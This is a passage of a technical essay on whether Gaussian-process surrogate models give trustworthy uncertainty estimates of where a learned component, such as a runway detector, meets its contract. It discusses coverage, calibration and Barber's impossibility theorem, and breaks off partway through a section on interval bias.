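# Trustworthiness of surrogate-model estimates of where a learned component meets its contract

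## Mapping where a learned component succeeds

A learned component is software whose behaviour comes from training on examples rather than from rules a programmer wrote, such as a neural network that finds the runway in a camera image. Such components work better in some conditions than in others, so an engineer deciding where to allow one needs a map of how often it does its job in each set of conditions. Nobody can run enough tests to draw that map directly. Engineers usually rely instead on a surrogate, a statistical model that takes little computation to run and is fitted to a limited number of trials. The usual choice is a Gaussian process, which estimates the success rate in untested conditions and gives the uncertainty of each estimate.

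A surrogate model's stated uncertainty is harder to check than the accuracy of its estimate. An engineer can compare the estimate with new trials at a few conditions, but the uncertainty matters most at conditions that have no trials.

### Conditions, contracts and success rates

*Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) studies a neural network that detects runways for an autonomous cargo aircraft. Two numbers describe each approach: the glide slope (the angle of descent), from 1 to 7 degrees, and the distance to the runway, from 0.1 to 4 nautical miles. A simulator turns each pair of numbers into an image, and the network either finds the runway or misses it.

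One such pair is an operating condition, written $x$, and the whole rectangle of pairs is the operating domain. The requirement that the network find the runway is the contract, which a single run either meets or fails. The satisfaction probability $p(x)$ is the probability that the component meets its contract in one run at condition $x$. (Moss and colleagues count failures, so their surrogate estimates $1-p(x)$. Nothing turns on the difference.)

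$p(x)$ can lie strictly between 0 and 1 only if something outside $x$ varies from run to run, such as cloud, the height of the sun or noise in the camera. So $p(x)$ depends on the detector, on which circumstances the engineer left out of $x$, and on how those circumstances vary during the trials. If the trials use only clear midday images, $p(x)$ is the success rate under those conditions.

The direct way to estimate $p(x)$ is to run the component $m$ times at one condition and calculate the fraction of passes, which has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(x)(1-p(x))/m}$. If the true success rate is 0.95, a standard error of 0.01 requires 475 runs. A coarse grid of 20 glide slopes by 20 distances requires 190,000 runs, and adding a third circumstance, such as visibility, at 20 levels brings the total to 3.8 million. A surrogate avoids most of these runs by assuming that neighbouring conditions have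 similar success rates, so a trial at a glide slope of 3 degrees is also evidence about 3.2 degrees.

If the outcome of a trial is partly random, the engineer can repeat the trial at one condition $x$ and count the passes, say 17 out of 20. This count follows a binomial distribution with success probability $p(x)$. If the simulator is deterministic, repeating a trial adds no information, because the same glide slope and distance always produce the same image and the same verdict. In that case $p(x)$ is either 0 or 1, and the map reduces to a boundary between passing and failing conditions.

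Sometimes a run also yields a margin, a real number that is positive when the run meets the contract and measures by how much. Quindlen, Topcu and colleagues (2017), in *Active Sampling for Closed-loop Statistical Verification of Uncertain Nonlinear Systems*, give the example of an aircraft autopilot that must stay within 35 feet of its starting altitude for 50 seconds while it turns. The margin is 35 minus the largest deviation in feet, so a run that strays by 30 feet has a margin of 5 and one that strays by 60 has a margin of −25. Signal temporal logic, a formal language for requirements on quantities that change over time, extends the margin to compound requirements under the name robustness degree. For several requirements joined by "and", the robustness degree is the smallest of their margins.

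A margin carries more information than a pass/fail verdict, since its sign gives the verdict and its size shows how close the run came to the opposite one. This helps most where the component nearly always passes, because shrinking margins can warn that the contract is in danger while every run still passes. But many contracts have no natural margin, such as one that only checks whether a detection was missed. Researchers still fit Gaussian processes to margins. *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (2026) does so, calling the margin a "limit state function".

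### The Gaussian process

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. Rasmussen and Williams (2006), in the standard textbook *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning*, define it as a collection of random variables, one for each input, such that any finite number of them have a joint Gaussian distribution. A mean function and a kernel fully determine the process, and together they make up the prior before any data are collected. The mean function gives the expected value at each condition, and modellers usually set it to zero. The kernel $k(x,x')$ gives the covariance between the values at two conditions.

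The kernel carries nearly all the assumptions. In the words of Duvenaud, in *The Kernel Cookbook*, its choice determines "almost all the generalization properties" of the model. Most common kernels depend only on the distance $r$ between two conditions. The Gaussian kernel, also called the squared exponential, is

$$k(r) = s^2 \exp\left(-\frac{r^2}{2\ell^2}\right),$$

where $s^2$ is the prior variance and $\ell$ is the lengthscale, roughly the distance over which the function can change appreciably. The Matérn family adds a parameter $\nu$ for roughness. Its three simplest members are

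$$k_{1/2}(r) = s^2 e^{-r/\ell}, \qquad k_{3/2}(r) = s^2\left(1+\frac{\sqrt3\,r}{\ell}\right)e^{-\sqrt3\,r/\ell},$$

$$k_{5/2}(r) = s^2\left(1+\frac{\sqrt5\,r}{\ell}+\frac{5r^2}{3\ell^2}\right)e^{-\sqrt5\,r/\ell}.$$

Functions drawn with $\nu=1/2$ are continuous but jagged, with no derivative anywhere. In the mean-square sense, those with $\nu=3/2$ have one derivative and those with $\nu=5/2$ have two. As $\nu$ goes to infinity, the family approaches the Gaussian kernel, whose functions have derivatives of every order. Rasmussen and Williams report statistician Michael Stein's objection that such strong smoothness is unrealistic for many physical processes, but the Gaussian kernel remains a very common choice. Glide slope and distance have different units, so modellers often give each its own lengthscale.

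Trials turn the prior into a posterior. Suppose $n$ trials at conditions $x_1,\dots,x_n$ gave margins $y=(y_1,\dots,y_n)$, each equal to the true function value plus independent Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma_n^2$. Let $K$ be the $n\times n$ matrix of kernel values between the tried conditions, and $k_x$ the column of kernel values between a new condition $x$ and each tried one. The posterior at $x$ is again Gaussian, with mean and variance

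$$\mu(x) = k_x^{\top}(K+\sigma_n^2 I)^{-1}y,$$

$$\sigma^2(x) = k(x,x) - k_x^{\top}(K+\sigma_n^2 I)^{-1}k_x.$$

The posterior mean is a weighted sum of the observed margins. The posterior variance is the prior variance minus an amount that reflects how closely the kernel correlates $x$ with the conditions already tried. The 95 per cent credible interval is $\mu(x)\pm1.96\,\sigma(x)$, which contains 95 per cent of the posterior probability.

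The observed margins $y$ appear in the first formula but not the second, so the variance depends only on the inputs, as Rasmussen and Williams point out in their chapter *Regression*. Suppose there is a single noise-free trial at a distance of 2 nautical miles, with prior variance 1 and a Gaussian kernel of lengthscale 1 nautical mile. At a distance of 3 nautical miles the kernel value is $e^{-1/2}\approx0.61$, so the posterior variance is $1-0.61^2\approx0.63$ and the standard deviation is 0.80. These figures are the same whatever margin the trial produced, so even a surprising result does not change the interval's width. If the lengthscale is 3 nautical miles instead, the standard deviation at the same place drops to 0.32, so a different assumption about smoothness narrows the interval by more than half.

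Results do reach the variance by one indirect route, through the fitted parameters. The engineer rarely has grounds for choosing $\ell$, $s$ and $\sigma_n$ in advance, and the common practice is to choose the values that make the observed data most probable. Averaging over all functions under the prior gives the marginal likelihood $L$, whose logarithm is

$$\log L = -\tfrac12\, y^{\top}(K+\sigma_n^2 I)^{-1}y \;-\; \tfrac12\log\left|K+\sigma_n^2 I\right| \;-\; \tfrac{n}{2}\log 2\pi.$$

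The first term is higher for parameters that fit the data better. The second penalises flexible models, which spread their probability over so many possible data sets that each gets little. A numerical optimiser then searches for the maximum but may stop at a local one.

Rasmussen and Williams fitted a model to data they drew from a process with lengthscale 1 and noise standard deviation 0.1. When they fixed the lengthscale at 0.3 and refitted the other parameters, the noise estimate fell to 0.00005 and the model fitted every fluctuation in the data as signal. With a lengthscale of 3, the noise estimate rose to 0.89 and the model fitted a slowly varying curve, with the remaining variation treated as noise. The marginal likelihood was clearly higher at the true values. If the overlong lengthscale were selected on another data set, the model would treat a real local dip in a detector's performance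 as noise.

Fixing the kernel parameters in advance can also be unreliable. On an adaptive controller, Quindlen and colleagues found that a surrogate that kept its initial values could make more errors as simulations accumulated. They note that a full Bayesian treatment would average over all plausible parameter values, but they judged this intractable and so they too used the single best-fitting set. The resulting interval is therefore calculated as if the lengthscale were known exactly.

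### From a latent value to a probability

A Gaussian process can take any real value, but a probability must lie between 0 and 1. For pass/fail data, the modeller therefore uses the process to model a latent (unobserved) function $f(x)$, then converts it to a success probability $p(x)$ with a link function. The probit link sets $p(x)=\Phi(f(x))$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. The logistic link sets $p(x)=1/(1+e^{-f(x)})$. With either link, $f(x)=0$ gives a success probability of one half.

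Because pass/fail counts are binomial rather than Gaussian, the exact posterior has no closed form, and software approximates it with a Gaussian. The Laplace approximation centres the Gaussian on the posterior's peak. Expectation propagation gives each tested condition a Gaussian factor and refines these factors in turn until their means and variances settle. With binomial counts, the variance of $f(x)$ depends on the test results. If twenty out of twenty trials pass, the results barely limit how high $f$ could be, since latent values of 3 and 5 both predict a pass almost every time.

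A single reported probability can have a wide credible interval that the number alone doesn't show. Suppose the posterior for $f(x)$ has mean 2 and standard deviation 1. Averaging $p(x)=\Phi(f(x))$ over that posterior gives $\Phi(2/\sqrt{1+1})\approx0.92$, but the 95 per cent credible interval for $p(x)$ runs from 0.52 to above 0.999. *Sample-Efficient Counterfactual Tuning for Compressor Pressure Control* (2025) scores each candidate controller by this kind of average, which estimates the probability that the controller passes its specification.

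Moss and colleagues replaced each 0 or 1 with a number just inside the unit interval, applied the inverse of the logistic link to get a finite latent value, and used the ordinary regression formulas on those values. This keeps the algebra exact but brings back the regression variance, which does not depend on the results. They also used a Matérn kernel with $\nu=1/2$ and preset parameters, so the results could not affect the variance indirectly either. One failure among twenty passes therefore shifts the surrogate's mean but does not change its standard deviation.

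### Smoothed model checking

Computer science has a well-developed method for fitting the whole function $p(x)$ from scattered pass/fail runs. Model checking determines whether a mathematical model of a system satisfies a logical formula, and statistical model checking does this by simulating the model many times at one fixed setting and counting the runs that satisfy the formula. Bortolussi, Milios and Sanguinetti (2016), in *Smoothed model checking for uncertain Continuous-Time Markov Chains*, treat all settings at once. A continuous-time Markov chain is a system that jumps between discrete states at random moments, with rates that depend on its parameters. An epidemic model, for example, may have an infection rate and a recovery rate as parameters. The parameters correspond to $x$ and the formula corresponds to the contract.

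The method puts a Gaussian process prior with a Gaussian kernel on the latent function, uses the probit link and the exact binomial distribution of the counts, and computes the posterior by expectation propagation. A theorem justifies the smooth prior by showing that $p(x)$ is smooth for these Markov chains under mild conditions, but the theorem does not extend to neural networks.

In one experiment, the formula required an epidemic to die out between times 100 and 120. Bortolussi and colleagues varied both rates over a grid of 256 settings and ran 10,000 simulations at each to closely approximate the true probability of satisfying the formula. With 10 simulations per setting, smoothed model checking had a root-mean-square error of 0.024. Statistical model checking, which treats each setting separately, had an error of 0.089 with 10 simulations per setting and needed about 100 to reach 0.027.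 Smoothed model checking needed about a tenth as many simulations entirely because it shares information between neighbouring settings.

The surrogate saves simulations but does not always save time. For the epidemic model, where each simulation takes almost no time, the surrogate took 37 seconds and the plain method took 1.2. For a slower model of a viral infection, the surrogate took 65 seconds and the plain method took 1,204. *Smoothed Model Checking for Uncertain Continuous Time Markov Chains* (Bortolussi, Milios and Sanguinetti, 2014), the first version of the work, claimed a speed-up of several orders of magnitude, which the journal version reduced to "considerably faster". The computation needed for the matrix algebra grows with the cube of the number of settings tried. *Scalable Stochastic Parametric Verification with Stochastic Variational Smoothed Model Checking* (2022) replaces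 expectation propagation with an approximation that needs less computation, so that the method can handle larger data sets.

The 2016 experiments are good evidence that the estimate is accurate, but weaker evidence that its intervals are reliable. Bortolussi and colleagues report that the 95 per cent intervals for the epidemic had an average width of 0.078 with 10 simulations at each of the 256 settings, and that they narrowed as data accumulated. But a narrow interval is useful only if it contains the true value, and an average width and an average error do not give the share of settings at which it did. They advise running simulations until the posterior variance is small enough, which is sound if the variance is right but stops the testing too early if the variance is underestimated.

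### Two probabilities that look alike

Surrogates produce two percentages that readers easily confuse. One is the chance $p(x)$ that a run at $x$ passes. The other is the posterior probability, often called the model's belief, that $p(x)$ exceeds a required threshold. Work by Quindlen and colleagues on autopilots and adaptive controllers distinguishes them clearly because it treats the same kind of system first without randomness and then with it.

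When there is no randomness, the Gaussian process models the margin directly, and the posterior probability of a positive margin is $\Phi(\mu(x)/\sigma(x))$. Suppose this probability is 0.8 for some initial roll and pitch of the aircraft. The autopilot either always holds altitude from that condition or never does, so the 0.8 reflects only the evidence so far, not the fraction of runs that succeed. More simulations would move it towards 0 or 1.

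With randomness, such as turbulence, both quantities exist side by side. Quindlen, Topcu and colleagues (2017), in *Closed-Loop Statistical Verification of Stochastic Nonlinear Systems Subject to Parametric Uncertainties*, assume that the margin at each condition has a Gaussian distribution with an unknown mean $m(x)$ and a standard deviation $\varepsilon$ that is the same everywhere. Then $p(x)=\Phi(m(x)/\varepsilon)$, a fixed fact about the system. The surrogate supplies a posterior for $m(x)$ with mean $\mu(x)$ and variance $\sigma^2(x)$, and averaging over it gives the estimate

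$$\hat p(x)=\Phi\left(\frac{\mu(x)}{\sqrt{\sigma^2(x)+\varepsilon^2}}\right).$$

The belief that $p(x)$ is at least a threshold $\tau$ follows from the same posterior by a different formula:

$$\Pr\left(p(x)\ge\tau \mid \text{data}\right)=\Phi\left(\frac{\mu(x)-\varepsilon\,\Phi^{-1}(\tau)}{\sigma(x)}\right).$$

The estimate adds turbulence, measured by $\varepsilon$, and ignorance, measured by $\sigma$, while the belief keeps them separate. The table works through two hypothetical conditions with $\varepsilon=1$, one with many trials nearby and one with few.

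| | Many trials nearby | Few trials nearby |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior mean of the margin, $\mu$ | 1.51 | 2.12 |
| Posterior standard deviation, $\sigma$ | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Estimated chance that a run passes | 93% | 93% |
| Belief that $p(x)\ge0.90$ | 99% | 80% |
| Belief that $p(x)\ge0.95$ | 9% | 68% |

An engineer who saw only the estimated pass rate would treat the two conditions alike. If the requirement is a success rate of 0.90, the well-tested condition almost certainly meets it and the other may well not. If the requirement is 0.95, the well-tested condition almost certainly falls short, but the other might still meet it. *Bayesian Statistical Parametric Verification and Synthesis by Machine Learning* (Bortolussi, Sanguinetti and Silvetti, 2018) uses the belief this way. Its method marks a region as above or below the threshold once the posterior probability reaches 0.95, and runs new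 simulations where that probability is near one half.

Quindlen and colleagues instead measure confidence in $\hat p(x)$ by the posterior variance of the pass probability. Chebyshev's inequality then bounds the probability of an error of at least $a$ by the variance divided by $a^2$. They warn against using their approximate variance directly in the inequality and recommend using it to rank conditions instead. In tests on an adaptive controller, excluding the 5 per cent of conditions with the largest variance reduced the mean absolute error by 12 to 22 per cent.

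Good ranking is a much weaker property than a correct interval. Multiplying or dividing every variance on the map by ten changes every interval but leaves the ranking the same. Even an exact variance would not guarantee a correct interval, because the probability in the bound is a posterior probability and depends on what the prior assumed about the margin's distribution, the constant noise and the kernel.

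Any credible interval a surrogate produces can be wrong even when it is calculated correctly. Suppose the runway detector passes all its trials at glide slopes of 3 and 4 degrees but fails in a thin band around 3.5 degrees, where glare off the wet runway reaches the camera. With a lengthscale of 2 degrees, the surrogate will give a high success rate at 3.5 degrees and a narrow interval around it, because no trial fell inside the band to reveal the failures. Whether the interval is right depends on the component, the kernel and the trials.

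## What a confidence statement about success rate can promise

The surrogate's narrow interval was wrong at 3.5 degrees, inside the glare, but the surrogate could still be right "95 per cent of the time" in some other sense. The meaning of that figure depends on whether it is taken over possible values of the unknown success rate, over repeated sets of trials, or over the conditions at which someone might read the map.

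### Credible and confidence intervals

Suppose the runway detector passes all of 20 runs at a glide slope of 4 degrees. A credible interval for $p(x)$ depends on a prior. If the engineer treats every success rate as equally likely beforehand, the posterior puts 95 per cent of its probability above 0.867. If the engineer starts from a more optimistic prior, equivalent to 19 earlier passes, the same 20 runs give a lower limit of 0.928.

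A confidence interval needs no prior. Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2015), in *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals*, define it as an interval produced by a procedure whose intervals contain the true value in a stated share of repeated samples, whatever that value is. For 20 passes out of 20, the standard procedure gives a lower limit of 0.861, because a detector with that success rate would pass all 20 runs 5 per cent of the time.

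Coverage shows the difference between the two. Suppose the true success rate is 0.90. All 20 runs then pass in 12 per cent of repetitions, and in those repetitions the optimistic prior puts the lower limit at 0.928, above the true rate. With one or more failures, the limit falls below 0.90. So at this success rate the 95 per cent credible limit is below the true rate in only 88 per cent of repetitions, although the engineer calculated it correctly.

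Coverage is a property of the procedure, and good coverage doesn't make each interval sensible either. Morey and colleagues give a deliberately silly procedure for estimating a population mean from two measurements, which reports all real numbers if the first measurement is larger than the second and an empty interval otherwise. This has exactly 50 per cent coverage, yet anyone who sees the interval knows whether it contains the mean.

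### One condition, most conditions or all conditions

A surrogate gives an interval $C(x)$ at every condition, so a coverage claim also has to specify the conditions. Coverage at one condition $x$ means

$$\Pr\big(p(x)\in C(x)\big)\ge 0.95,$$

where the probability is over repeated sets of trials. Average coverage means that the inequality holds when $x$ is itself a random draw from the operating domain, a definition that Genovese and Wasserman (2008), in *Adaptive Confidence Bands*, trace to work by the statistician Grace Wahba in 1983. A confidence band promises the most:

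$$\Pr\big(p(x)\in C(x)\text{ for every }x\big)\ge 0.95.$$

A 95 per cent band has at least 95 per cent coverage at each condition, and therefore on average. But 95 per cent coverage on average does not guarantee that level at each condition, and having it at each condition does not guarantee a 95 per cent chance of covering all conditions at once.

Suppose glare creates a failure pocket, a small region where the success rate drops steeply. The detector succeeds 19 per cent of the time at glide slopes between 3.35 and 3.65 degrees, and 99 per cent of the time elsewhere in the domain of 1 to 7 degrees. The pocket takes up 5 per cent of the domain. The engineer tests only at whole degrees, with so many runs that the measured rates are always very close to 0.99, and fits a smooth surrogate that gives $0.99\pm0.01$ everywhere. In every repetition of the experiment, this interval contains the true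 success rate at all glide slopes except those in the pocket. Its average coverage over the domain is therefore 95 per cent, but its coverage as a band is zero because it never contains the whole success-rate curve.

Smoothing splines, a curve-fitting method closely related to Gaussian process regression, show the same pattern. According to *Bayesian views of generalized additive modelling* (2019), 95 per cent credible intervals for such curves have close to 95 per cent coverage averaged over the whole function, but can over- or under-cover at peaks and troughs. *Local and global asymptotic inference in smoothing spline models* (2012) warns that the intervals may be unreliable if one looks only at the peaks or troughs. A failure pocket is a trough in $p(x)$, and it is the part of the map an engineer most needs to get right.

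### Calibration is a different property

Calibration compares predicted probabilities with the outcomes of runs. A surrogate is perfectly calibrated if 95 per cent of the runs to which it gives a 95 per cent chance of passing do pass, and likewise for every other probability it gives. Engineers like this property because they can check it with pass/fail results, without knowing $p(x)$ anywhere.

The glare example has an overall pass rate of $0.95\times0.99+0.05\times0.19=0.95$, so a surrogate that gives 0.95 at every glide slope is perfectly calibrated. But the true success rate is either 0.99 or 0.19, so an interval of $0.95\pm0.01$ excludes the true rate at every condition. The table compares this surrogate with the one that gives 0.99.

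| | Surrogate giving 0.95 ± 0.01 | Surrogate giving 0.99 ± 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted pass rate | 95% | 99% |
| Actual pass rate | 95% | 95% |
| Coverage at 4 degrees | 0% | 100% |
| Coverage at 3.5 degrees | 0% | 0% |
| Average coverage over glide slopes | 0% | 95% |
| Coverage at all glide slopes at once | 0% | 0% |

Surrogates more detailed than a constant can fail in the same way. Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2020), in *Distribution-free binary classification*, prove that a predictor is perfectly calibrated if and only if, for some grouping of the conditions, it gives each condition the average pass rate of its group. The predictor equals $p(x)$ when each condition is its own group, and the overall pass rate when all conditions form one group. Suppose the detector does worse at longer distances and has a glare pocket at every distance. A surrogate that ignores glide slope and gives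 the average pass rate at each distance is perfectly calibrated, and its estimates fall plausibly with distance, but it overstates the success rate in every pocket.

Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, measure this hidden error for classifiers. They split the expected squared difference between prediction and outcome, known as the Brier score, into three parts:

- The calibration loss comes from predictions that differ from the pass rate among runs with the same prediction.
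- The grouping loss is the variance of the true probability among cases with the same prediction.
- The irreducible loss comes from the randomness of the outcomes themselves.

The surrogate that gives 0.95 has a calibration loss of 0, a grouping loss of 0.0304 and an irreducible loss of 0.0171, a total of 0.0475. The surrogate that gives 0.99 has the same grouping and irreducible losses but a calibration loss of 0.0016, a total of 0.0491. Lower scores are better, so an engineer who chose by Brier score would pick the surrogate that gives 0.95, whose intervals are wrong everywhere.

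Nobody can calculate the grouping loss exactly without knowing $p(x)$, but Perez-Lebel and colleagues estimate a lower bound for it. They divide the cases that share a prediction into regions and compare the regions' pass rates. With this method they found grouping loss in modern image and language networks, particularly on data unlike the training data. The method works less well for small pockets. If the engineer divides the glide slopes into six regions, each one degree wide, the region from 3 to 4 degrees has a pass rate of 0.75 and the others 0.99. The lower bound is then 0.0080, about a quarter of the true grouping loss, because the pocket shares its region with conditions where the detector works well.

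A calibration guarantee gives an interval for the average pass rate over all conditions that received the same prediction. Gupta and colleagues show that if a surrogate's predictions are within 0.02 of that average, the prediction $\pm0.02$ is a valid interval for it. Because the interval describes only the average, it can completely hide a pocket of failures.

### Barber's theorem

Average coverage is the weakest of the three coverage promises. Even so, no method can keep it for every possible component and also give intervals that become narrow with enough data. Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, proved this from three premises:

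1. The trial conditions are independent random draws from some distribution, and the new condition $x$ comes from the same distribution.
2. No single condition has positive probability. Any continuous distribution over glide slopes satisfies this, and it means that no condition ever occurs twice.
3. The interval has at least 95 per cent average coverage whatever the success-rate function $p$ is, however irregular, and whatever the distribution of conditions.

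If we code a pass as 1 and a failure as 0, then under these premises the interval for $p(x)$ must also contain the outcome of a new run at $x$ with probability at least 95 per cent.

This is surprising because an average is usually much easier to estimate than a single outcome. Suppose $p(x)=0.9$ everywhere. With a million trials, we would hope for an interval such as 0.899 to 0.901. But that interval contains neither 0 nor 1, so it never contains the outcome of a run. An interval that always contained 1 would include the outcomes of only the 90 per cent of runs that pass. To reach 95 per cent, it must also contain 0 at least half the time, and an interval that contains both 0 and 1 includes every possible success rate.

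Barber gets a stronger limit from a more general version of the theorem. The interval must have at least a 95 per cent probability of containing any random number between 0 and 1 that averages $p(x)$ at each condition and is otherwise independent of the interval. The outcome of a run is one such number. When $p(x)=0.9$, another equals 1 with probability 0.8 and is otherwise uniform between 0 and 1, since its average is $0.8+0.2\times0.5=0.9$. A uniform number falls inside an interval with probability equal to the interval's length. So even if the interval always contains 1, its expected length $E$ must satisfy $0.8+0.2E\ge0.95$, which gives $E\ge0.75$.

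The general formula uses $t$ for the constant success rate and $a$ for the permitted share of misses, which is 0.05 for a 95 per cent interval. For $t\le\frac12$, the expected length is at least

$$\ell(t,a)=\begin{cases}2(1-a)\,t & \text{if } a\ge\tfrac12,\\[2pt] \dfrac{t}{2a} & \text{if } t\le a<\tfrac12 \text{ and } a>0,\\[6pt] 1-\dfrac{a}{2t} & \text{if } a<t,\\[4pt] 0 & \text{if } a=t=0.\end{cases}$$

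For $t>\frac12$, the limit is $\ell(1-t,a)$. A success rate of 0.9 therefore gives $\ell(0.1,0.05)=1-0.05/0.2=0.75$, and a success rate of 0.99 gives $\ell(0.01,0.05)=0.01/0.1=0.1$.

| Success rate at every condition | Least expected length of a 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.95 |
| 0.9 | 0.75 |
| 0.95 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 | 0.10 |
| 0.999 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0 |

The formula does not include the number of trials, so, in Barber's words, "an infinite sample size does not lead to infinite precision". This limits precision most for mediocre components and only slightly for very good ones, but it can still matter for a good one. An interval of length 0.1 within the range 0 to 1 starts no higher than 0.90, so it can't show that a component with a true success rate of 0.99 meets a threshold of 0.95.

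When $p(x)$ varies, a method can shorten its intervals by missing more often at some success rates than at others, and Barber's general lower bound on length allows for the best such choice. For the detector with the glare pocket, this bound is about 0.14. The interval $0.99\pm0.01$ achieves 95 per cent average coverage on that detector with a length of only 0.02. This is consistent with the bound because the surrogate happens to do well on this detector, and a procedure that gives such short intervals must fall below 95 per cent on some other one.

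### Why more data does not help

The proof constructs that other component from a detector that succeeds 90 per cent of the time at every condition. It draws a list of a billion conditions at random and assigns each one a fixed outcome, which is a pass with probability 0.9 and a failure with probability 0.1. This defines a second detector, whose operating conditions all come from the list and whose success rate is 1 or 0 at each of them.

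Each detector now gets 1,000 trials. The chance that any condition on the list comes up twice, counting the new condition, is at most $1{,}000^2$ divided by a billion, or one in a thousand. If none does, the data from the two detectors look the same, with about 90 per cent passes at scattered conditions and no pattern in the failures. A valid procedure's intervals must contain the second detector's success rate, which at each condition is 1 or 0 and equals the outcome of a run there. Since the data look the same, the procedure must give the same intervals for the first detector. A longer list makes the remaining difference arbitrarily small for any number of trials.

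*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) illustrates the difficulty with a set of data points that fits both a smooth curve with noisy outcomes and a jagged curve with almost no noise. No finite number of points is enough to establish that the smooth curve is the true one.

Better statistics would not remove the limit, because Barber constructs a procedure that nearly reaches it. The procedure groups conditions with similar estimated success rates and deliberately randomizes the intervals. If the success rate is 0.9 everywhere and data are plentiful, it gives the whole range from 0 to 1 about half the time, and otherwise an interval from a random starting point up to 1. The average length is close to 0.75. These intervals have the promised coverage but are about as uninformative as those from the silly procedure for estimating a mean.

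### Which premises can an engineer drop?

Nobody believes that a network would behave like the second detector, passing every time at 3.500 degrees and failing every time at 3.501, with no pattern across billions of such points. The theorem still applies to any method whose guarantee covers such detectors, so an engineer who rules them out has made an assumption about $p$.

The problem remains if each trial records a margin instead of a pass or failure. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove a similar limit for the average of any quantity with known upper and lower bounds. Suppose an altitude margin always lies between −50 and 50 feet and has a standard deviation of 10 feet between runs at the same condition. A 95 per cent interval for its mean at each condition must then have an expected length of at least 1.9 feet, however many trials there are. This limit is mild, but if the margin has no upper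 or lower bound, the expected length is infinite. Gaussian process regression gives finite intervals for unbounded margins because it assumes Gaussian noise and a kernel.

The premise about repeated conditions is the easiest for an engineer to change. Lee and Barber (2021), in *Distribution-free inference for regression*, study conditions that take a limited number of distinct values. They define the effective support size $M$ as the smallest number of conditions that account for most of the probability. The limit remains if $M$ is much larger than $n^2$, where $n$ is the number of trials. If $M$ is much smaller, intervals valid for every $p$ can become narrow as data accumulate, and their smallest achievable length is proportional to $M^{1/4}/n^{1/2}$.

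The square appears because a repeat is a pair of trials that share a condition, and $n$ trials form about $n^2/2$ pairs. With 1,000 trials spread at random over equally likely conditions, the expected number of repeats is about 62 if there are 8,000 conditions and about one half if there are a million. Repeats matter because they can distinguish the two detectors in Barber's proof. Two runs at the same condition give different results 18 per cent of the time if the success rate is 0.9 everywhere, but never if every condition is a certain pass or a certain failure.

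Lee and Barber turn this into a procedure. The engineer first guesses $p$, for example by fitting a surrogate to half the data. For conditions that repeat in the other half, the procedure compares the observed pass rate with the guess and subtracts the part of the difference that chance would explain. The result estimates the typical error of the guess, which sets the width of the intervals. A bad guess widens the intervals but does not invalidate them. Because chance determines which conditions repeat, the repeated conditions are informative about the rest, and the intervals can be narrow even when most conditions have no trials.

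This result makes grids more attractive. At Lee and Barber's rate, if the guess is good, adding visibility at 20 levels requires about $\sqrt{20}\approx4.5$ times as many trials to keep the intervals the same length, instead of 20 times as many. But the coverage is still an average over conditions, so the intervals can miss the true success rate at every condition in a pocket that fills 5 per cent of the grid. Lee and Barber leave a practical and accurate version of the procedure to future work.

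An engineer who wants coverage at particular conditions can simply repeat trials there. With $m$ runs at one condition, Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far an average of independent results strays from its mean, gives the interval

$$\hat p\pm\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/a)}{2m}},$$

where $\hat p$ is the observed pass rate. This holds for any component. With 475 runs and $a=0.05$, the margin of error is 0.06, and Angelopoulos and colleagues note that more refined inequalities give narrower intervals. To cover the success rates at all seven whole degrees from 1 to 7 at once, the engineer can divide the 5 per cent among them and use $a=0.05/7$, which raises the margin of error to 0.08. But seven correct intervals at whole degrees give no information about 3.5 degrees unless something connects the success rate there with the rates at 3 and 4.

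Dividing the domain into cells includes all the conditions between grid points, but the interval then describes the average success rate over a cell, not the rate at a single condition. If the engineer draws 475 conditions at random between 3 and 4 degrees and runs one trial at each, the same formula gives a valid interval for that cell's average. In the glare example the average is 0.75, so a typical interval runs from 0.69 to 0.81. This interval contains neither the true success rate in the pocket, 0.19, nor the rate around it, 0.99.

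### The assumption behind a narrow interval

So a method can give narrow intervals for $p(x)$ throughout a continuous domain only if it assumes something about $p$, usually that it is smooth. Suppose the success rate can change by at most a fixed amount per unit of distance between conditions. Barber notes that the average error of a nearest-neighbour estimate, which averages the outcomes of nearby trials, then shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/(2+d)}$, where $d$ is the number of circumstances that make up a condition. Halving the error takes 16 times as many trials when the circumstances are just glide slope and distance, and 128 times as many when there are five.

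Assumptions about how smoothly the success rate varies across conditions must come at least partly from outside the trials. No method can learn the smoothness from the data and shorten its intervals to match while keeping its coverage at every condition. In a Gaussian process, the kernel supplies these assumptions.

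## Whether Gaussian process credible intervals cover the truth

A Gaussian process's 95 per cent credible interval at any condition contains the true value 95 per cent of the time, averaged over functions drawn at random from the prior that the kernel defines and over trials with the assumed noise. But a runway detector has a single success-rate function, and the engineer needs to know how often the interval would contain that function's value over repeated sets of trials. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) distinguishes these two kinds of coverage and notes that credible intervals do not in general guarantee the second. Where a guarantee exists, it typically holds only in the limit of unlimited data.

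*Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (2025) links the problem to the interval's width, which doesn't depend on the true function when the kernel is fixed. An interval wide enough for functions typical of the prior can therefore be too narrow for a rougher function.

### The error that the interval leaves out

A Gaussian process estimates the value at a condition with a weighted average of results, mostly from nearby trials. Noise scatters this average around its expected value. The expected value is itself biased wherever the function bends, because averaging flattens peaks and fills in troughs. The posterior variance accounts for noise and for the amount of bias expected under the prior. If the true function is rougher than expected under the prior, the bias exceeds that amount and the interval does not widen to match.

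Suppose an autopilot's mean altitude margin is 12 feet at most initial roll angles, but falls in a straight line to 4 feet at a roll of 20 degrees and then rises again, which makes a trough 10 degrees wide. Single runs scatter around the mean with a standard deviation of 4 feet. An engineer averages 25 runs spread evenly over the 4 degrees around the bottom. The expected average is 5.6 feet, so the bias is 1.6 feet, and the standard error is 0.8 feet. If $b$ is the bias divided by the standard error, the usual 95 per cent interval has coverage

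$$\Phi(1.96-b)-\Phi(-1.96-b).$$

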